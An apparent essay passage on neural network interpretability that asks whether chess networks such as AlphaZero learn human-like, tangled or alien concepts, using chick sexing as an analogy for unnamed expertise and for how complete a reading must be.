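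The participants were members of the public, and expertise research suggests that experts might get different results, because they recognize patterns and know words that novices don't. That is presumably why Lin and colleagues asked chess players to rate LC0's features. A feature that looks meaningless to most people might be obvious to a radiologist or a botanist. Whether a feature can be understood therefore depends on the person examining it as well as on the network, and some of AlphaZero's concepts may be understandable only to some of the best players in the world.

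### Shared, alien or partly readable

Some researchers expect good learners to converge on the same concepts because those concepts describe real regularities. Losing a queen usually loses the game, so keeping track of queens helps any system that learns to win. AlphaZero is the best evidence for this view, since it arrived at the usual piece values without human help, and a second training run developed concepts in much the same way. But similar concepts did not lead to similar choices. In one well-known opening position, two training runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and two others gave nearly as much to a different one. People consider the two replies equally good.

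Chess masters share terms such as "fork" and "open file", but most of their chunks, the patterns of pieces they recognize, have no name. A network could likewise represent every concept in a chess textbook and still store most of its knowledge in patterns that no textbook mentions, so finding human concepts in a network would not show that people have words for most of its knowledge.

Others think that the representations of strong networks are tangled or alien. Human concepts must fit in a small short-term memory and be easy to pass on in words, and neither limit applies to a network. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper layers of their chess network "alien" because probes for human concepts lose accuracy there. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may succeed partly through "superhuman" features.

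The history of chick sexing suggests that failing to name a feature is weak evidence that it has no simple description. People had kept poultry for millennia before anyone found a visible difference between day-old males and females, in the 1920s. Biederman looked at published pictures of the difference on and off for almost two decades without seeing it, but the eventual explanation took a minute to read.

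Tangled and alien concepts should also give different results as tools improve. If a network holds ordinary concepts in a tangled form, better tools should produce features that people can name. If the concepts are alien, people should still be unable to name the features, even when those features are consistent and affect the network's choices. People might then have to learn them from examples, as the grandmasters may have done.

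A third position is that interpretability should aim for useful partial readings instead of a full translation. Chess coaches improve their students' play without passing on everything they know, and the sheet on chick sexing raised novices' accuracy by more than 20 percentage points even though it left out the rare types. Partial readings can also be improved, because the cases where a named variable fails show researchers where to look next, as queen exchanges did for AlphaZero.

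The more harm a mistake would do, the more complete a reading has to be. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers 1 cent for each bird they classified correctly and charged them 35 cents for each error. A sexer who was right 95% of the time would have lost 80 cents on every 100 birds, and one who was right 99.4% of the time would have earned about 78 cents. The break-even point was 97.2%, so the simple rule was not enough for that job without the exceptions. A few named variables may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how a chess network usually chooses its moves, but ruling out a rare and harmful error requires knowing how the network handles the cases those variables leave out.
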